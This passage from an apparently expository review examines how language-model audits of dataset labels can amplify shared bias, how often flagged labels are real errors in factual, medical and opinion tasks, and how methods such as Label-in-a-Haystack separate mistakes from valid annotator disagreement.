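σ(*w* + Δ) if the label is correct, and σ(−*w* + Δ) if it is wrong

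where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)), *w* is how informative the check is, and Δ is how strongly the shared bias favours the existing label. Take *w* = 1. Without any bias, checkers approve a correct label 73% of the time and a wrong one 27% of the time. If a shared bias adds Δ = 2 in favour of a wrong label, checkers approve it 73% of the time too. Repeating the check cannot distinguish that label from a correct one that no bias favours.

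A system that treats the checks as independent will still grow more certain. With these numbers, each approval multiplies its odds that the label is correct by about 2.7, and each rejection divides them by the same amount. After 20 checks of the wrong label, approvals would outnumber rejections by about nine on average. A system that started from even odds would then put the odds that the label was correct at roughly 10,000 to 1. Yang and colleagues prove more generally that confidence in a wrong label can grow without limit under a persistent shared bias.

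They also identify conditions in which asking for a fresh label, instead of a verdict on the existing one, resolves the ambiguity. Their method considers both explanations, that the label is right or that the checkers share a bias, and chooses the next check accordingly. In simulations where shared bias made repeated checks unreliable, it cut the combined cost of checking and errors by 4.65% on average, compared with tracking correctness and bias separately. The gain is modest, and the method needs estimates of how strong the biases are. It also assumes that one of two labels is true. On a contested comment, agreement among checkers shows only that they read it the same way. How often models share errors is an empirical question.

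### From replacement to amplification

Training can enlarge a skew that correction has introduced. After flipping, 20% of the contested comments in the example still have an "offensive" label. If a classifier cannot distinguish these from the other contested comments by their text, and always outputs the most likely label, it will label every contested comment "not offensive", reducing the 20% to 0%.

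*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) illustrates the mechanism with photographs of female healthcare workers. Nothing in the images shows whether each woman is a doctor or a nurse, and the dataset has twice as many nurses as doctors. The most accurate classifier labels them all nurses. A classifier that samples its answers in proportion to the training labels would keep the original ratio by labelling two-thirds of them nurses, but it would be less accurate.

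This kind of loss can happen without correction, since a classifier that outputs the most likely label would also have turned the original 40% into 0%. Correction causes the loss when it turns a majority label within one kind of comment into a minority label. Suppose the contested comments come in two recognisable kinds, 200 of each, and annotators labelled 60% of the first kind and 20% of the second "offensive", which again makes 160 in total. A classifier trained on these labels would label the first kind "offensive". If the audit flips half of the "offensive" labels in each kind, the rates fall to 30% and 10%, and a classifier trained on the corrected labels would label both kinds "not offensive".

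#### How the loop behaves over many rounds

Taori and Hashimoto studied what happens when a model's outputs join the data that train its successor. In each round, people label *m* new items and the current model labels *k*, and developers retrain on everything collected so far. If training never shifts the measured bias by more than δ from that of the training data, and δ does not grow as the dataset does, the total shift is at most

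δ(*m* + *k*) / *m*

however many rounds there are. With δ at two percentage points, the limit is four points if the model labels half of the new items and ten points if it labels 80% of them.

Their experiments include a stable case and a runaway one. In the stable case, half of the pictures in an image collection showed dogs, and the share of "dog" predictions rose by only 0.8 percentage points over 90 rounds with 80% model labels. Accuracy also improved because the dataset was growing, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the drift. The runaway case used pictures of activities such as cooking, in categories where about 70% of the people were labelled "female". The first model already predicted "female" for 90% of them, and after 16 rounds this share had risen to 97% with 80% model labels and 95% with 50%. In categories where most people were labelled "male", the share of "male" predictions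 rose.

Text generation showed a similar contrast. The average number of quotation marks, used as a sign of repetitive output, rose over 13 rounds from 0.4 to 0.6 when the model sampled its words, but from 2.5 to 5.7 when it searched for the most likely continuation. The second increase exceeded the theoretical bound, probably because text generated by this search was not guaranteed to stay close to the training data.

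The bound may be optimistic for automated correction because Taori and Hashimoto assume that human labels don't change once collected. A pipeline that audits everything also passes new human labels through the model. If it replaces every label that conflicts with the model's, *m* is no longer a count of labels free of the model's influence, so the guarantee doesn't hold.

Running the same audit twice does not compound the skew, since the auditor already agrees with every label it is confident about. Something has to change between rounds. The builders might lower the threshold, or retrain the auditor on its own corrections so that it becomes confident about more items. Suppose each new round flips half of the remaining "offensive" labels on contested comments. Their share falls from 40% to 20%, then 10%, then 5%. More generally, if each round's auditor is confident about a fresh random share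 *g* of the contested items, the share after *r* rounds is

*s* + (1 − *g*)*ʳ*(*a* − *s*)

which approaches the auditor's own rate, *s*, whatever the annotators' rate was.

*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves a result of the same form for linear regression, a simple statistical model. The model generates artificial data, a verifier rejects points too far from its own predictions, and the model retrains on the rest. As long as the amount of accepted data keeps growing, the model converges on the verifier's estimate of the relationship between the variables. A stricter verifier speeds up the convergence but does not change the estimate the model converges on.

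The first rounds can look like a success because filtering removes random error, but a model with a slightly biased verifier then levels off or gets worse as the verifier's bias begins to outweigh this benefit. In a simulation with a biased verifier, 60 rounds of retraining brought the model to the verifier's position instead of the true one. With handwritten digits, a verifier trained on 60,000 real images produced large improvements, while weaker verifiers led to an early plateau or decline. These experiments filtered artificial data, not human labels, so they support the worry about audits only by analogy. Yi and colleagues also note that their theory assumes a single true answer, which may not exist for language.

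A model can also improve on general measures while its treatment of different groups gets worse. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) reports that when language models were trained repeatedly on synthetic biographies, demographic disparities widened even when the models got better at predicting text.

### When a model's own labels help

Training on a model's own labels can amplify bias, but in some circumstances it provably removes errors. In *Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy*, Das, Dhillon and colleagues (2024) considered a dataset with two classes that a straight boundary separates perfectly, where each label has the same chance of being wrong, independently of the others. They trained a classifier on these labels, replaced all the labels with its predictions, and trained again.

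The second classifier is more accurate than the first if the noise is heavy enough and the dataset is neither too small nor too large. Because the errors are random, the first classifier largely averages them out and then corrects many wrong labels, especially those far from the boundary. In one illustration, retraining raised accuracy from 89% to 97.67% when the classes were well separated but brought no improvement when they were close together.

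Das and colleagues also tested retraining only on items where the model's prediction matched the given label, which resembles a filtering audit. This improved accuracy by 6.4% on an image dataset whose labels they had scrambled to protect privacy.

The assumptions behind these gains don't hold for contested comments, which have no single true label. The disagreement over them is often more than random noise. They also tend to lie near the boundary, where retraining helps least. An outside auditor also introduces a skew that does not average out, however many items it labels.

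The formulas show when the skew should not grow. Flipping labels barely changes the totals if few items are contested, if the auditor is unsure about the contested items, or if it labels items "offensive" at the same rate as the annotators. A later classifier preserves the remaining variety if its outputs match the proportions in its training data. Over repeated rounds, a steady supply of human labels that no model has edited limits the drift.

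### The case for the model's estimate

If a dataset is meant to show what a group thinks, one person's label is a poor measurement, and replacing it with a better estimate of the group's view could make the dataset more representative. The worked example leaves out this possibility because it treats each annotator's label as worth protecting.

Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, develop this argument formally. They take as their target the share of a group that would judge an item toxic, and compare ways of estimating it. The expected squared error of an average of *n* estimates is

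μ² + γ*V* + (1 − γ)*V* / *n*

where μ is the bias the estimates have in common, *V* is their variance, and γ is the correlation between their remaining errors. More estimates shrink only the last term. People vary a lot, so a small sample of them has a large last term. A language model gives nearly the same answer every time, so its error is almost all bias. The model wins if its squared bias and variance together come to less than the error of the few people a project can afford.

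A group member's label is an unbiased estimate of the group's opinion, but its variance is high. If 40% of the group would call a comment toxic, one label has an expected squared error of 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.24, and the average of four independent labels has an expected squared error of 0.06. A model that always estimated 15% would be wrong by 25 percentage points every time, but its squared error would be 0.25², or about the same as that of the four-label average.

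The experiments support the argument. For each of 120 online comments, the researchers used judgements from about 54 women, 54 men and 15 non-binary people to calculate the share of each group that found it toxic. They then asked language models and separate groups of people to estimate those shares. For all three groups, a single estimate from any of three GPT models had a lower error than a single person's estimate. For women's views, one model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's labels.

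Amin and colleagues expect models to do best when the group is broad, the budget is small, or the available annotators do not belong to the group. They do not recommend replacing people generally, and in their results the models' advantage fades for some narrower groups. On a second dataset, about the safety of chatbot conversations, errors rose in all 16 models as the target narrowed from college-educated people to college-educated women and then to college-educated Black and Latino women. Narrowing the target from Generation Z to its less-educated men did not consistently raise errors.

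Models can also estimate each group's average well but fail to detect where groups differ. When human estimators from the groups concerned estimated the gap between men's and non-binary people's judgements of each comment, their estimates had a correlation of 0.31 with the actual gaps. For three of the reasoning models, the correlation was between 0.05 and 0.08. The best models did about as well as people at estimating the gap between women and men. Aesthetic, political and cultural judgements have not been tested, and Amin and colleagues caution against assuming that the advantage carries over to them.

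Their result does not justify flipping labels, for two reasons. First, errors in single human labels largely cancel across a dataset, but a bias that the model repeats does not. If every one of 400 contested comments would offend 40% of the group, labelling each comment with one randomly chosen member's judgement would give an overall rate of 40%, give or take about 2.5 percentage points. A model that estimated 15% each time would give 15%, however many comments it judged. Real models' errors vary from comment to comment and partly cancel, so the error in the overall rate would usually be smaller. For women's judgements, the average bias was about 10 points for Gemma 3 12B and 9 for Ministral 3 14B. The versions of these models without post-training had much less bias but more variable answers.

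The other reason is that an auditing model usually decides whether a comment is toxic, whereas Amin and colleagues asked models what percentage of a group would find it toxic. Reasoning sometimes led models to judge the comment themselves instead of estimating the group's view. For one comment that insulted men as a group, Qwen3 32B reasoned that non-binary people were not the target and estimated that 42% of them would find it toxic, when the actual figure was 89%.

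Even a perfect estimate would not prevent the loss in the worked example. If an auditor correctly estimated that 40% of people found each contested comment offensive, but had to give each comment a single label, it would label them all "not offensive". To use the estimate without that loss, builders would have to store it as a soft label, separate from the annotators' own labels.

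## Audits checked by experts on factual tasks

On factual tasks, an expert can often settle a dispute between an auditing model and an annotator by consulting a source, so audits of these tasks give the clearest evidence of how often disputed labels are wrong. Nahum and colleagues did the most detailed audit, which they posted in 2024 and published in 2025 at EMNLP, a conference on language processing.

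### How often the model was right

In all four datasets, the label records whether one text is factually consistent with another. MNBM contains machine-written news summaries, and BEGIN contains chatbot replies based on Wikipedia passages. VitaminC pairs claims with Wikipedia sentences, many from before or after an edit. PAWS pairs sentences with near-copies made by swapping some words or by translating them by machine into another language and back.

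The researchers took 160 test items from each dataset. The ensemble behind their main results combines only GPT-4 and PaLM 2; they ran Llama 3 and Mistral for comparison. Two of the researchers acted as the experts. They relabelled every item on which the ensemble disagreed with the original label, however low its confidence, and did so without seeing either label. Where the ensemble agreed with the original label, the researchers used that label as the gold label without review.

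| Dataset | Disputed labels | Confirmed errors | Share of disputes that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM | 39.4% (63 items) | 16.9% (27) | 43% |
| BEGIN | 34.4% (55) | 21.2% (34) | 62% |
| VitaminC | 17.5% (28) | 8.1% (13) | 46% |
| PAWS | 22.5% (36) | 6.2% (10) | 28% |

The item counts and the last column are calculated from the published percentages. In total, the ensemble disputed 182 labels, and the experts found that 84 of them (46%) were wrong. Flipping every disputed label would have corrected those 84 errors and introduced 98 new ones. Only BEGIN would have ended up with fewer errors, and on PAWS errors would have risen from 10 to 26.

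The samples are small, so the error rates are imprecise. The lower bounds of the 95% confidence intervals for the full datasets' error rates range from 3.0% for PAWS to 15.8% for BEGIN. The counts also don't match, because the paper's table of expert agreement covers 222 items, 40 more than the disagreement rates imply.

Many of the mistakes were probably lapses of attention. When the experts discussed their disagreements, 69% of the resulting changes were from "consistent" to "inconsistent", typically because one expert had spotted a contradiction the other had missed.

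### Precision and the confidence threshold

An audit's precision is the share of flagged labels that are real errors. In this study, precision rose with the ensemble's confidence. Above 95% confidence, more than two-thirds of the disputed labels were errors. Precision over all disputes was 46%, so it must have been below 46% for disputes at lower confidence, and flipping those labels would have introduced more errors than it fixed. All four models showed the same general trend when the researchers tested them separately, although it was flatter for Mistral.

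A higher threshold also leaves more errors in the dataset. Nahum and colleagues could not fully measure this effect because nobody checked the labels that the ensemble accepted. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) could measure it because people had relabelled all 50,000 validation images in ImageNet, a collection of photographs. Guo compared the original labels with the predictions of ordinary image classifiers, not language models. When one particular classifier's prediction differed from the label, the label was wrong 28% of the time, compared with 11.1% for the whole collection. When the predictions of all 66 classifiers in the main group differed from the label, it was wrong 61% of the time. But requiring all 66 to differ found only about a fifth of the wrong labels, while using the single classifier found more than 60%.

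### Training on the altered labels

Nahum and colleagues also tested automated correction. They flagged labels outside the test set at several confidence thresholds, then either removed the flagged items or flipped their labels. They trained two versions of DeBERTa-v3, a small language model, on the altered data and tested both against the gold labels. One version already had training in textual inference.

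They measured performance by ROC AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen consistent item higher than a randomly chosen inconsistent one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Results improved as the threshold rose, and at high thresholds both filtering and flipping beat the unaltered data, by up to 4%. The researchers think flipping beat filtering because it keeps more training data and because these datasets contain so many errors.

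A little label noise can make a model more robust, so the researchers also removed or flipped the same number of labels at random. This brought no comparable gain, and random flipping did more damage than random filtering. The improvement therefore depended on which labels the ensemble selected. But the training items had no gold labels, so the experiment can't show how many of the flipped labels were errors.

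### The labels that nobody checked

The experts reviewed only disputed items, so a gold label could differ from the original only by changing to the ensemble's answer. Their decisions could therefore raise the ensemble's score but not lower it. The ensemble agreed with 458 of the 640 original labels (71.6%) and with 542 of the gold labels (84.7%). The FDA's warning about retesting only the disagreements between two diagnostic tests applies here too.

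Suppose the ensemble and the original annotators made the same mistake on *s* of the 458 items they agreed on. If the experts were right about every disputed item, the ensemble's true accuracy is

(542 − *s*) / 640

and correcting all the labels would raise its measured accuracy by (84 − *s*) / 640.

*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) gives some idea of how large *s* might be. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of test-takers together. Land applied it to language models' answers and found that 81% of the flagged items were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the unflagged items. If 3% of the 458 unchecked labels were wrong, *s* would be about 14, and the ensemble's gain would fall from 13.1 percentage points to 10.9. The gain would disappear only if 18% of those labels were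 wrong. So the original labels probably understated the ensemble's accuracy, but by less than the published comparison suggests. The datasets would also contain more errors than the experts confirmed.

Land's 3% comes from a different method and different benchmarks, and other auditors miss more. Guo used two models that can interpret images to check the labels in ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs chosen because a classifier got them wrong. The models judged 4.0% of the labels wrong. A person who labelled a sample without seeing the original labels put the figure at 10%, and the models missed most of the errors the person found.

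The two authors who served as experts had a stake in the method's success, although hiding both labels from them limited the opportunity for bias. They and the models judged every item by the same general standard of factual consistency, while the original annotators had followed each dataset's own instructions. MNBM's annotators had looked for hallucinations, for example, and BEGIN's had sorted replies into three categories that another team later reduced to two. Some of the labels counted as errors may therefore have been reasonable under the original instructions.

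#### Higher scores and changed rankings

Nahum and colleagues scored nine models against both sets of labels and concluded that language models may be up to 15% better at this task than the original labels indicated. That is a relative increase, from a ROC AUC of 0.81 to 0.93 in GPT-4's case. Six of the nine models show the pattern:

| Model | Part of the ensemble? | ROC AUC, original → gold | Rank, original → gold |
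|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Yes | 0.81 → 0.93 | 3 → 1 |
| PaLM 2 | Yes | 0.81 → 0.91 | 6 → 3 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.81 → 0.91 | 4 → 4 |
| Llama 3 | No | 0.75 → 0.86 | 7 → 6 |
| DeBERTa-v3 with inference training | No | 0.93 → 0.91 | 1 → 2 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | No | 0.84 → 0.80 | 2 → 8 |

The two models that rose furthest in the ranking made up the ensemble used to select labels for expert review, so the selection may have favored them. But GPT-4o's score rose as much as PaLM 2's, even though GPT-4o was not in the ensemble. Being in the ensemble therefore explains little of the general increase, although mistakes shared by language models could still inflate all their scores. PaLM 2's rise of three places also means little, because its score matched GPT-4o's to two decimal places under both sets of labels.

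DeBERTa-v3's fall from second to eighth is more informative. It had trained on uncorrected labels from the same datasets, and the researchers think it learned their skew towards "inconsistent". Of the items whose gold label differed from the original, 58% had the gold label "consistent", but DeBERTa-v3 predicted "consistent" for only 36%. If the researchers are right, testing it on the original labels would have raised its score for repeating the annotators' mistakes.

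### Results from other audits

Stronger models do not guarantee high precision, but one achieved it on school mathematics. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025), OpenAI's o1 reviewed 100 questions from the GSM8K collection and identified invalid ones with 98% precision. The model was given the official answer and several models' responses, and "invalid" covered ambiguous questions and grading problems as well as wrong answers.

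Precision was much lower on cybersecurity questions. The audit in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) flagged a question when at least half of the models chose the same answer and it differed from the official one. An automated verifier checked 998 flagged questions and found the official answer wrong in 23.8% of them and right in 65.4%, with most of the rest uncertain. The models had thus often agreed on a wrong answer, and changing the answer key to match them would have made the key less accurate.

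Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, audited MedCalc-Bench, which tests whether models can calculate medical risk scores from patients' notes. GPT-4 had helped produce the original labels, so the audit mostly corrected an older model's mistakes rather than those of human annotators. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro calculated each score five times without seeing the existing label, using web search and a program for the arithmetic. The researchers accepted a new label only if at least four of the five answers matched. They estimate that at least 27% of the 1,047 test labels were wrong or impossible to calculate from the notes.

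Three physicians, who were also authors, then calculated scores for 50 of the most disputed items, mostly without seeing either label. Their answers matched the new label in 37 cases and the original in 10. The new labels were clearly better, but about a quarter of those checked did not match the physician's answer, despite the strict voting rule. Only one physician reviewed each item, and results from the most disputed items do not show how accurate the other new labels are.

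Ye and colleagues retested leading models and found that the original labels had understated the models' accuracy by 16 to 23 percentage points. Physicians had checked only a small part of the new answer key, so a model that makes the same mistakes as Gemini would get credit for them.

Precision also depends on what counts as confirmation. In *Generative Large Language Models Trained for Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports* (2025), two radiologists reviewed 200 reports that a specially trained version of Llama 3 had flagged. Both confirmed the error in 99 reports, and at least one did in 163, so precision is 50% if both must agree and 82% if one is enough. The choice of rule matters even more on preference data, where the question is less factual. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) reports 191 errors confirmed by one model, 118 by at least two of three, and 38 by all three.

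### Small errors and rare conditions

A labelling model that is right about nearly every item can still make the labels for a rare category unreliable. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations on Evaluation* (Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues, 2025) simulates this problem in radiology. Hospitals can have an LLM read radiologists' written reports and record which patients have a condition, then use those labels to test a model that reads the scans. The LLM here labels from scratch, but the same arithmetic applies to labels that an audit has changed.

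Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition that a test detects, and specificity is the share of people without it that the test correctly clears. If the scan-reading model is perfect, its measured sensitivity is

*p* × *Se* / [*p* × *Se* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *Sp*)]

where *p* is the share of patients with the condition, and *Se* and *Sp* are the sensitivity and specificity of the LLM's labels. Take 10,000 patients, of whom 1,000 have the condition, and an LLM that finds all 1,000 but also labels 10% of the 9,000 healthy patients as ill. The reference labels now list 1,900 patients as ill. The perfect model detects the 1,000 who really are, so its measured sensitivity is 1,000 / 1,900, or 53%, even though 91% of the labels are correct.

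The distortion grows quickly as the condition becomes rarer. These are the measured sensitivities of a perfect model when the LLM misses no real cases:

| Patients with the condition | LLM specificity 90% | 95% | 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 81% | 90% | 96% |
| 10% | 53% | 69% | 85% |
| 2% | 17% | 29% | 51% |
| 1% | 9% | 17% | 34% |

The bottom two rows apply the formula to rarer conditions than Chavoshi and colleagues simulated. Their abstract gives the 53% figure for a specificity of 95%, but their formula and main results give it for 90%. AI-Rx, a healthcare newsletter, reports a similar warning from research in the journal *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence*, that a 2% error rate in an LLM's labels can halve measured sensitivity. In the table, that happens when 2% of patients have the condition.

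Measured performance can also be too high if the scan-reading model and the LLM make the same mistakes. In one of the paper's examples, 30% of patients have the condition, the LLM's labels have 90% sensitivity and specificity, and the scan-reading model has 80% of each. Depending on how far their errors overlap, the formula gives the scan-reading model a measured sensitivity anywhere from 62% to 91%. (The paper gives 81.6% as the upper limit, but that figure results from dividing by the wrong total.)

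When errors are rare, false alarms can outnumber the errors an audit finds. *Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model* explains that if 1% of radiology reports contain an error and a model wrongly flags 10% of the others, it will raise about ten false alarms for every error it finds. It also cites a test on 10,000 real reports in which only 6% of GPT-4's flags were correct.

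### When a factual audit justifies changing labels

These results support using an LLM audit to decide which labels people should recheck. Even on PAWS, where most disputes were false alarms, 28% of disputed labels were wrong, compared with a confirmed 6% of labels in the whole sample. A reviewer who starts with the disputed labels will find mistakes much faster than one who checks labels at random.

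Automatic flipping requires stronger evidence. The auditor's precision on the dataset being corrected has to exceed one half at the chosen threshold. Builders can estimate this precision by having people relabel a sample of the flagged items without seeing either label, and they should do so separately for each category. Suppose 100 of 10,000 items belong to a rare category and all the labels are correct. An auditor that wrongly moves 2% of the other items into that category adds 198 errors. The dataset is still 98% correct, but two-thirds of the items in the rare category don't belong there.

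These audits don't justify flipping labels on matters of opinion, where experts have no source text to consult. Even with source texts, Nahum and colleagues' experts left a few items unresolved after discussion, and the researchers suggest these may reflect label variation rather than errors.

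## Tests of separating mistakes from valid disagreement

When experts have no source to consult, researchers need another way to tell a mistake from a defensible minority label. Each half of the definition of a label error suggests a test. Researchers can ask annotators whether they would withdraw their labels, or ask another person or a model whether a reasonable reading supports those labels.

### Asking annotators about their own labels

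In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four annotators labelled 500 sentence pairs for textual inference, choosing one or more of "entailment", "neutral" and "contradiction", and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each choice. At least a month later, they read all the anonymised explanations for each pair, including their own, and judged whether each one made sense for its label. The researchers counted a label as an error if nobody who had chosen it still accepted their own explanation for it.

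According to one text, a newspaper's price for preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece". Annotators compared this with the statement that preprints can cost as much as $5. Two chose "neutral" because the text gives no upper limit. Another chose "contradiction", explaining that the price was 5 or 6 cents, not $5, but rejected that explanation on rereading it. "Contradiction" therefore counted as an error, even though two of the other three annotators had accepted the explanation.

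The 500 pairs started with 878 distinct labels, or 1.76 per pair. Annotators withdrew 129 of them (15%), which left 1.5 per pair. The disagreement therefore contained both errors and label variation. The pairs came from a collection chosen for disagreement, so these proportions won't hold for ordinary datasets.

Majority votes by the other three annotators would have removed 236 labels, compared with 129 when annotators judged their own. In at least 107 cases, therefore, an annotator still defended a label that most of the others rejected. An audit risks deleting such labels if it lets anyone other than the original annotator decide, whether human or machine.

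Chew and colleagues reanalysed the same data and found that the odds of a label departing from the consensus were about nine times as high for ambiguous items, but the odds of annotators withdrawing their own labels were about a third lower. The paper measured ambiguity from the annotations themselves, which guarantees part of the first result. The annotators also differed in strictness. By the paper's estimates, a typical annotator accepts a typical explanation about 90% of the time, compared with 76% for an annotator one standard deviation stricter and 97% for one a standard deviation more lenient. Four annotators are too few to estimate these figures precisely, but the number of "errors" clearly depends on who is judging.

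Withdrawal is an imperfect test in other ways. Annotators read everyone else's reasons before judging their own, so some may have given in to the majority. An annotator might also reject a badly worded explanation for a good label. The procedure also takes a lot of time, about 20 minutes per pair for the four annotators combined.

#### Whether GPT-4 could find the withdrawn labels

Weber-Genzel and colleagues also had GPT-4 read the explanations and estimate the probability that each made sense, then ranked the labels from most to least suspect. Of the top 100, 46 were errors, compared with about 15 expected by chance. Ranking by the other annotators' judgements found 47. Datamaps, an older method that tracks a classifier's confidence in each label during training, found about 24, but it worked without the explanations, which most datasets lack.

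Of the 100 labels GPT-4 ranked most likely to be errors, at least 43 were valid labels on pairs with more than one valid label. Deleting all 100 would have removed almost as many valid labels as errors.

The best ranking used no language model judgements. It put the labels chosen by the fewest annotators first, with ties broken by Datamaps, and slightly outperformed the annotators' judgements of each other's labels. This method needs each annotator's labels, not just a gold label.

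### Models that write and judge the explanations

*EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025) used models for both rounds of work to avoid the cost of having people do them. Four models from the Llama and Qwen families listed every distinct explanation they could find for each of the three labels on the same 500 pairs, and the prompt allowed them to give none. The models then scored each explanation from 0 to 1, and a label counted as an error if all its explanations scored below a threshold.

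In the writing round, three of the models found reasons for all three labels on practically every pair, so this round ruled out almost no labels. A model's ability to explain a label is therefore no evidence that the label is reasonable, and separating mistakes from valid disagreement depends entirely on the scoring.

The larger Llama model gave explanations a higher average score when it saw them one at a time (0.85) than when it saw all its explanations for a pair together (0.65). At moderate thresholds, the models accepted most of the labels that annotators had stood by, but above about 0.7 they began to reject many of them. Zuo and colleagues chose the thresholds partly by comparing the results with the human judgements, so a team without such judgements could not expect the same agreement.

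The models were mostly poor at ranking labels by how likely they were to be errors. Of twelve combinations of model and prompt, only one beat Datamaps on average precision, a measure of the whole ranking. That combination gave the larger Llama model all four models' explanations, and 31 of the 100 labels it ranked highest were errors. The smaller models performed close to chance.

#### The effect on training

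The researchers then trained two small language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on different versions of the labels and tested the models on 550 other pairs, each labelled by 100 crowd workers. F1 combines the share of predicted labels that are right with the share of right labels that the model finds, so higher is better. KL divergence measures how much the model's predictions differ from the crowd's spread of labels, so lower is better.

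| Training labels | BERT: F1 / KL | RoBERTa: F1 / KL |
|---|---|---|
| All the annotators' labels | 0.58 / 0.17 | 0.62 / 0.17 |
| Without those the annotators withdrew | 0.55 / 0.25 | 0.61 / 0.25 |
| Without those the larger Llama model rejected | 0.61 / 0.19 | 0.68 / 0.18 |
| All three labels equally likely on every pair | 0.45 / 0.12 | 0.33 / 0.12 |

The Llama row uses the prompt that showed all four models' explanations. Across all the models and prompts, removing the rejected labels raised F1 in all 24 comparisons but worsened the divergence in 23. Zuo and colleagues emphasise that removing the models' "errors" worked better than removing the labels the annotators had withdrawn, but this is a weak comparison because removing the withdrawn labels was worse than doing nothing.

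The divergence is hard to interpret. In the last row, a model trained to treat every label as equally likely came closer to the crowd's votes than one trained on the annotators' labels. The measure heavily penalises overconfidence, and removing labels tends to make a model more confident. The crowd's votes probably also include mistakes of the kind the annotators withdrew, so a cleaner dataset could score worse for leaving them out. Neither measure can show whether the removed labels were errors.

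Zuo and colleagues warn that the models' biases could marginalise minority perspectives. They suggest keeping low-scoring labels as ambiguous cases for review.

### Label-in-a-Haystack

In *Humans Hallucinate Too*, Chochlakis, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied labels for emotions and moral judgements, where many items have several defensible labels. They call a label reasonable if someone who would have chosen a different one can still accept some reasoning that leads to it. Someone other than the annotator judges the label, so this test could reject some labels that annotators in the previous experiment continued to defend.

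The Label-in-a-Haystack method checks a label by testing whether the model repeats it, without asking the model whether the label is reasonable. The prompt starts with the ordinary task, such as choosing the emotions in a tweet. The first worked example is the item being checked, with its existing label. Between 5 and 75 other labelled items follow, and then the same item again without a label. If the model repeats the existing label, the label stands. If it gives a different answer, the method rejects the label and can replace it with the model's answer.

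Plain prediction rejects every label except the model's favourite. Showing the model a label makes that label more likely, which gives a plausible second choice a chance to survive. Suppose a model gives "anger" a probability of 0.60, "sadness" 0.35 and "joy" 0.05, and showing it a label multiplies that label's weight by ten. If the existing label is "sadness", its weight rises to 3.5, well above 0.60, and the model repeats it. If the existing label is "joy", its weight rises only to 0.5, and the model answers "anger". In this simplified version of the argument, a label *x* survives if

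*b* × *p*(*x*) > *p*(*y*)

where *p* is the model's probability before it sees the label, *y* is the most likely alternative, and *b* is the boost. With *b* = 1, this is plain prediction. With a very large *b*, the model copies anything.

An ordinary audit with a confidence threshold of 0.95 would flag neither "sadness" nor "joy" here, because the model is only 60% sure of "anger". Label-in-a-Haystack, by contrast, can catch an implausible label even when the model is unsure of the right one.

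#### Four tests

Chochlakis and colleagues set four tests for a model to pass before anyone uses it this way. None requires a collection of known errors, which makes the tests easier to run but limits what they can establish.

| Test | What the model must do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Nonconformity | Reject some of the dataset's labels, but only a few | It may reject the wrong ones |
| Diversity | Accept different annotators' labels at similarly high rates | A model that copies everything passes |
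| Noise rejection | Accept random labels only about as often as they happen to fit | Random labels are easier to spot than real mistakes |
| Rectification | When given a random label, answer closer to the original label than to the random one | The original may be wrong |

On tweets labelled with 11 emotions, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 passed all the tests except diversity, which the researchers tested only on other data. Smaller models often copied random labels. On GoEmotions, a dataset whose 27 emotions the researchers grouped into seven, only a few combinations of model and number of examples clearly passed. On a dataset of moral judgements, GPT-3.5 failed the noise rejection and rectification tests.

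To test how models handle diversity among annotators, the researchers took three annotators from GoEmotions and three from the moral dataset. Most models accepted each annotator's labels at similar, high rates, even though the overlap between annotators was as low as 0.43, where 1 means identical sets of labels. The worked examples in each prompt carried labels from the same annotator as the item being checked, so the model had some evidence of how that person labelled. This evidence isn't available in a dataset with only gold labels. Similar average rates for three people also don't show that models preserve rare views. Among the tweets, "trust" was the least common label and the one GPT-4o mini reproduced least reliably, with an F1 of 0.87, compared with 0.92 to 1.00 for the others.

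The models rejected aggregated labels more often than individual annotators' labels. This may be because voting on each emotion separately can produce a combination nobody chose. If one annotator chooses anger and sadness, another chooses anger and fear, and a third chooses sadness and fear, the majority label contains all three emotions. Builders should therefore check the individual votes before changing an odd-looking gold label, since the aggregation may have caused the mistake.

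#### Human judgements of the rejected labels

The researchers showed people a mix of labels the model had accepted and labels it had rejected, and asked whether each made sense under some reasonable interpretation. They also asked whether a rejected label or the model's replacement was better, without saying which was which.

| Model and dataset | Accepted labels that people found reasonable | Rejected labels that people found reasonable | Comparisons in which people preferred the replacement |
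|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, tweets | 25 of 30 (83%) | 4 of 30 (13%) | 41 of 56 (73%) |
| GPT-4o mini, tweets | 60 of 80 (75%) | 21 of 52 (40%) | 49 of 65 (75%) |
| GPT-4o mini, GoEmotions | 43 of 57 (75%) | 9 of 36 (25%) | 36 of 39 (92%) |
| GPT-3.5, tweets | 27 of 35 (77%) | 29 of 45 (64%) | 54 of 90 (60%) |
| Llama 3 70B, tweets | 31 of 45 (69%) | 28 of 45 (62%) | 26 of 38 (68%) |

The middle column is the most relevant to valid disagreement. GPT-4 rarely rejected a label that people found reasonable. GPT-4o mini did so in two out of five of its rejections on tweets, and the last two models did so in most of their rejections.

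The preferences can't fully separate mistakes from valid disagreement, because people may prefer the majority label even when a minority label is defensible. They do show that the method is better than plain prediction at choosing which labels to change. When GPT-4 simply labelled the tweets, people preferred its label to the original in only 28 of 60 comparisons.

The method also missed many labels that people found unreasonable. GPT-4o mini accepted the great majority of labels, and on tweets, people found a quarter of the accepted labels unreasonable.

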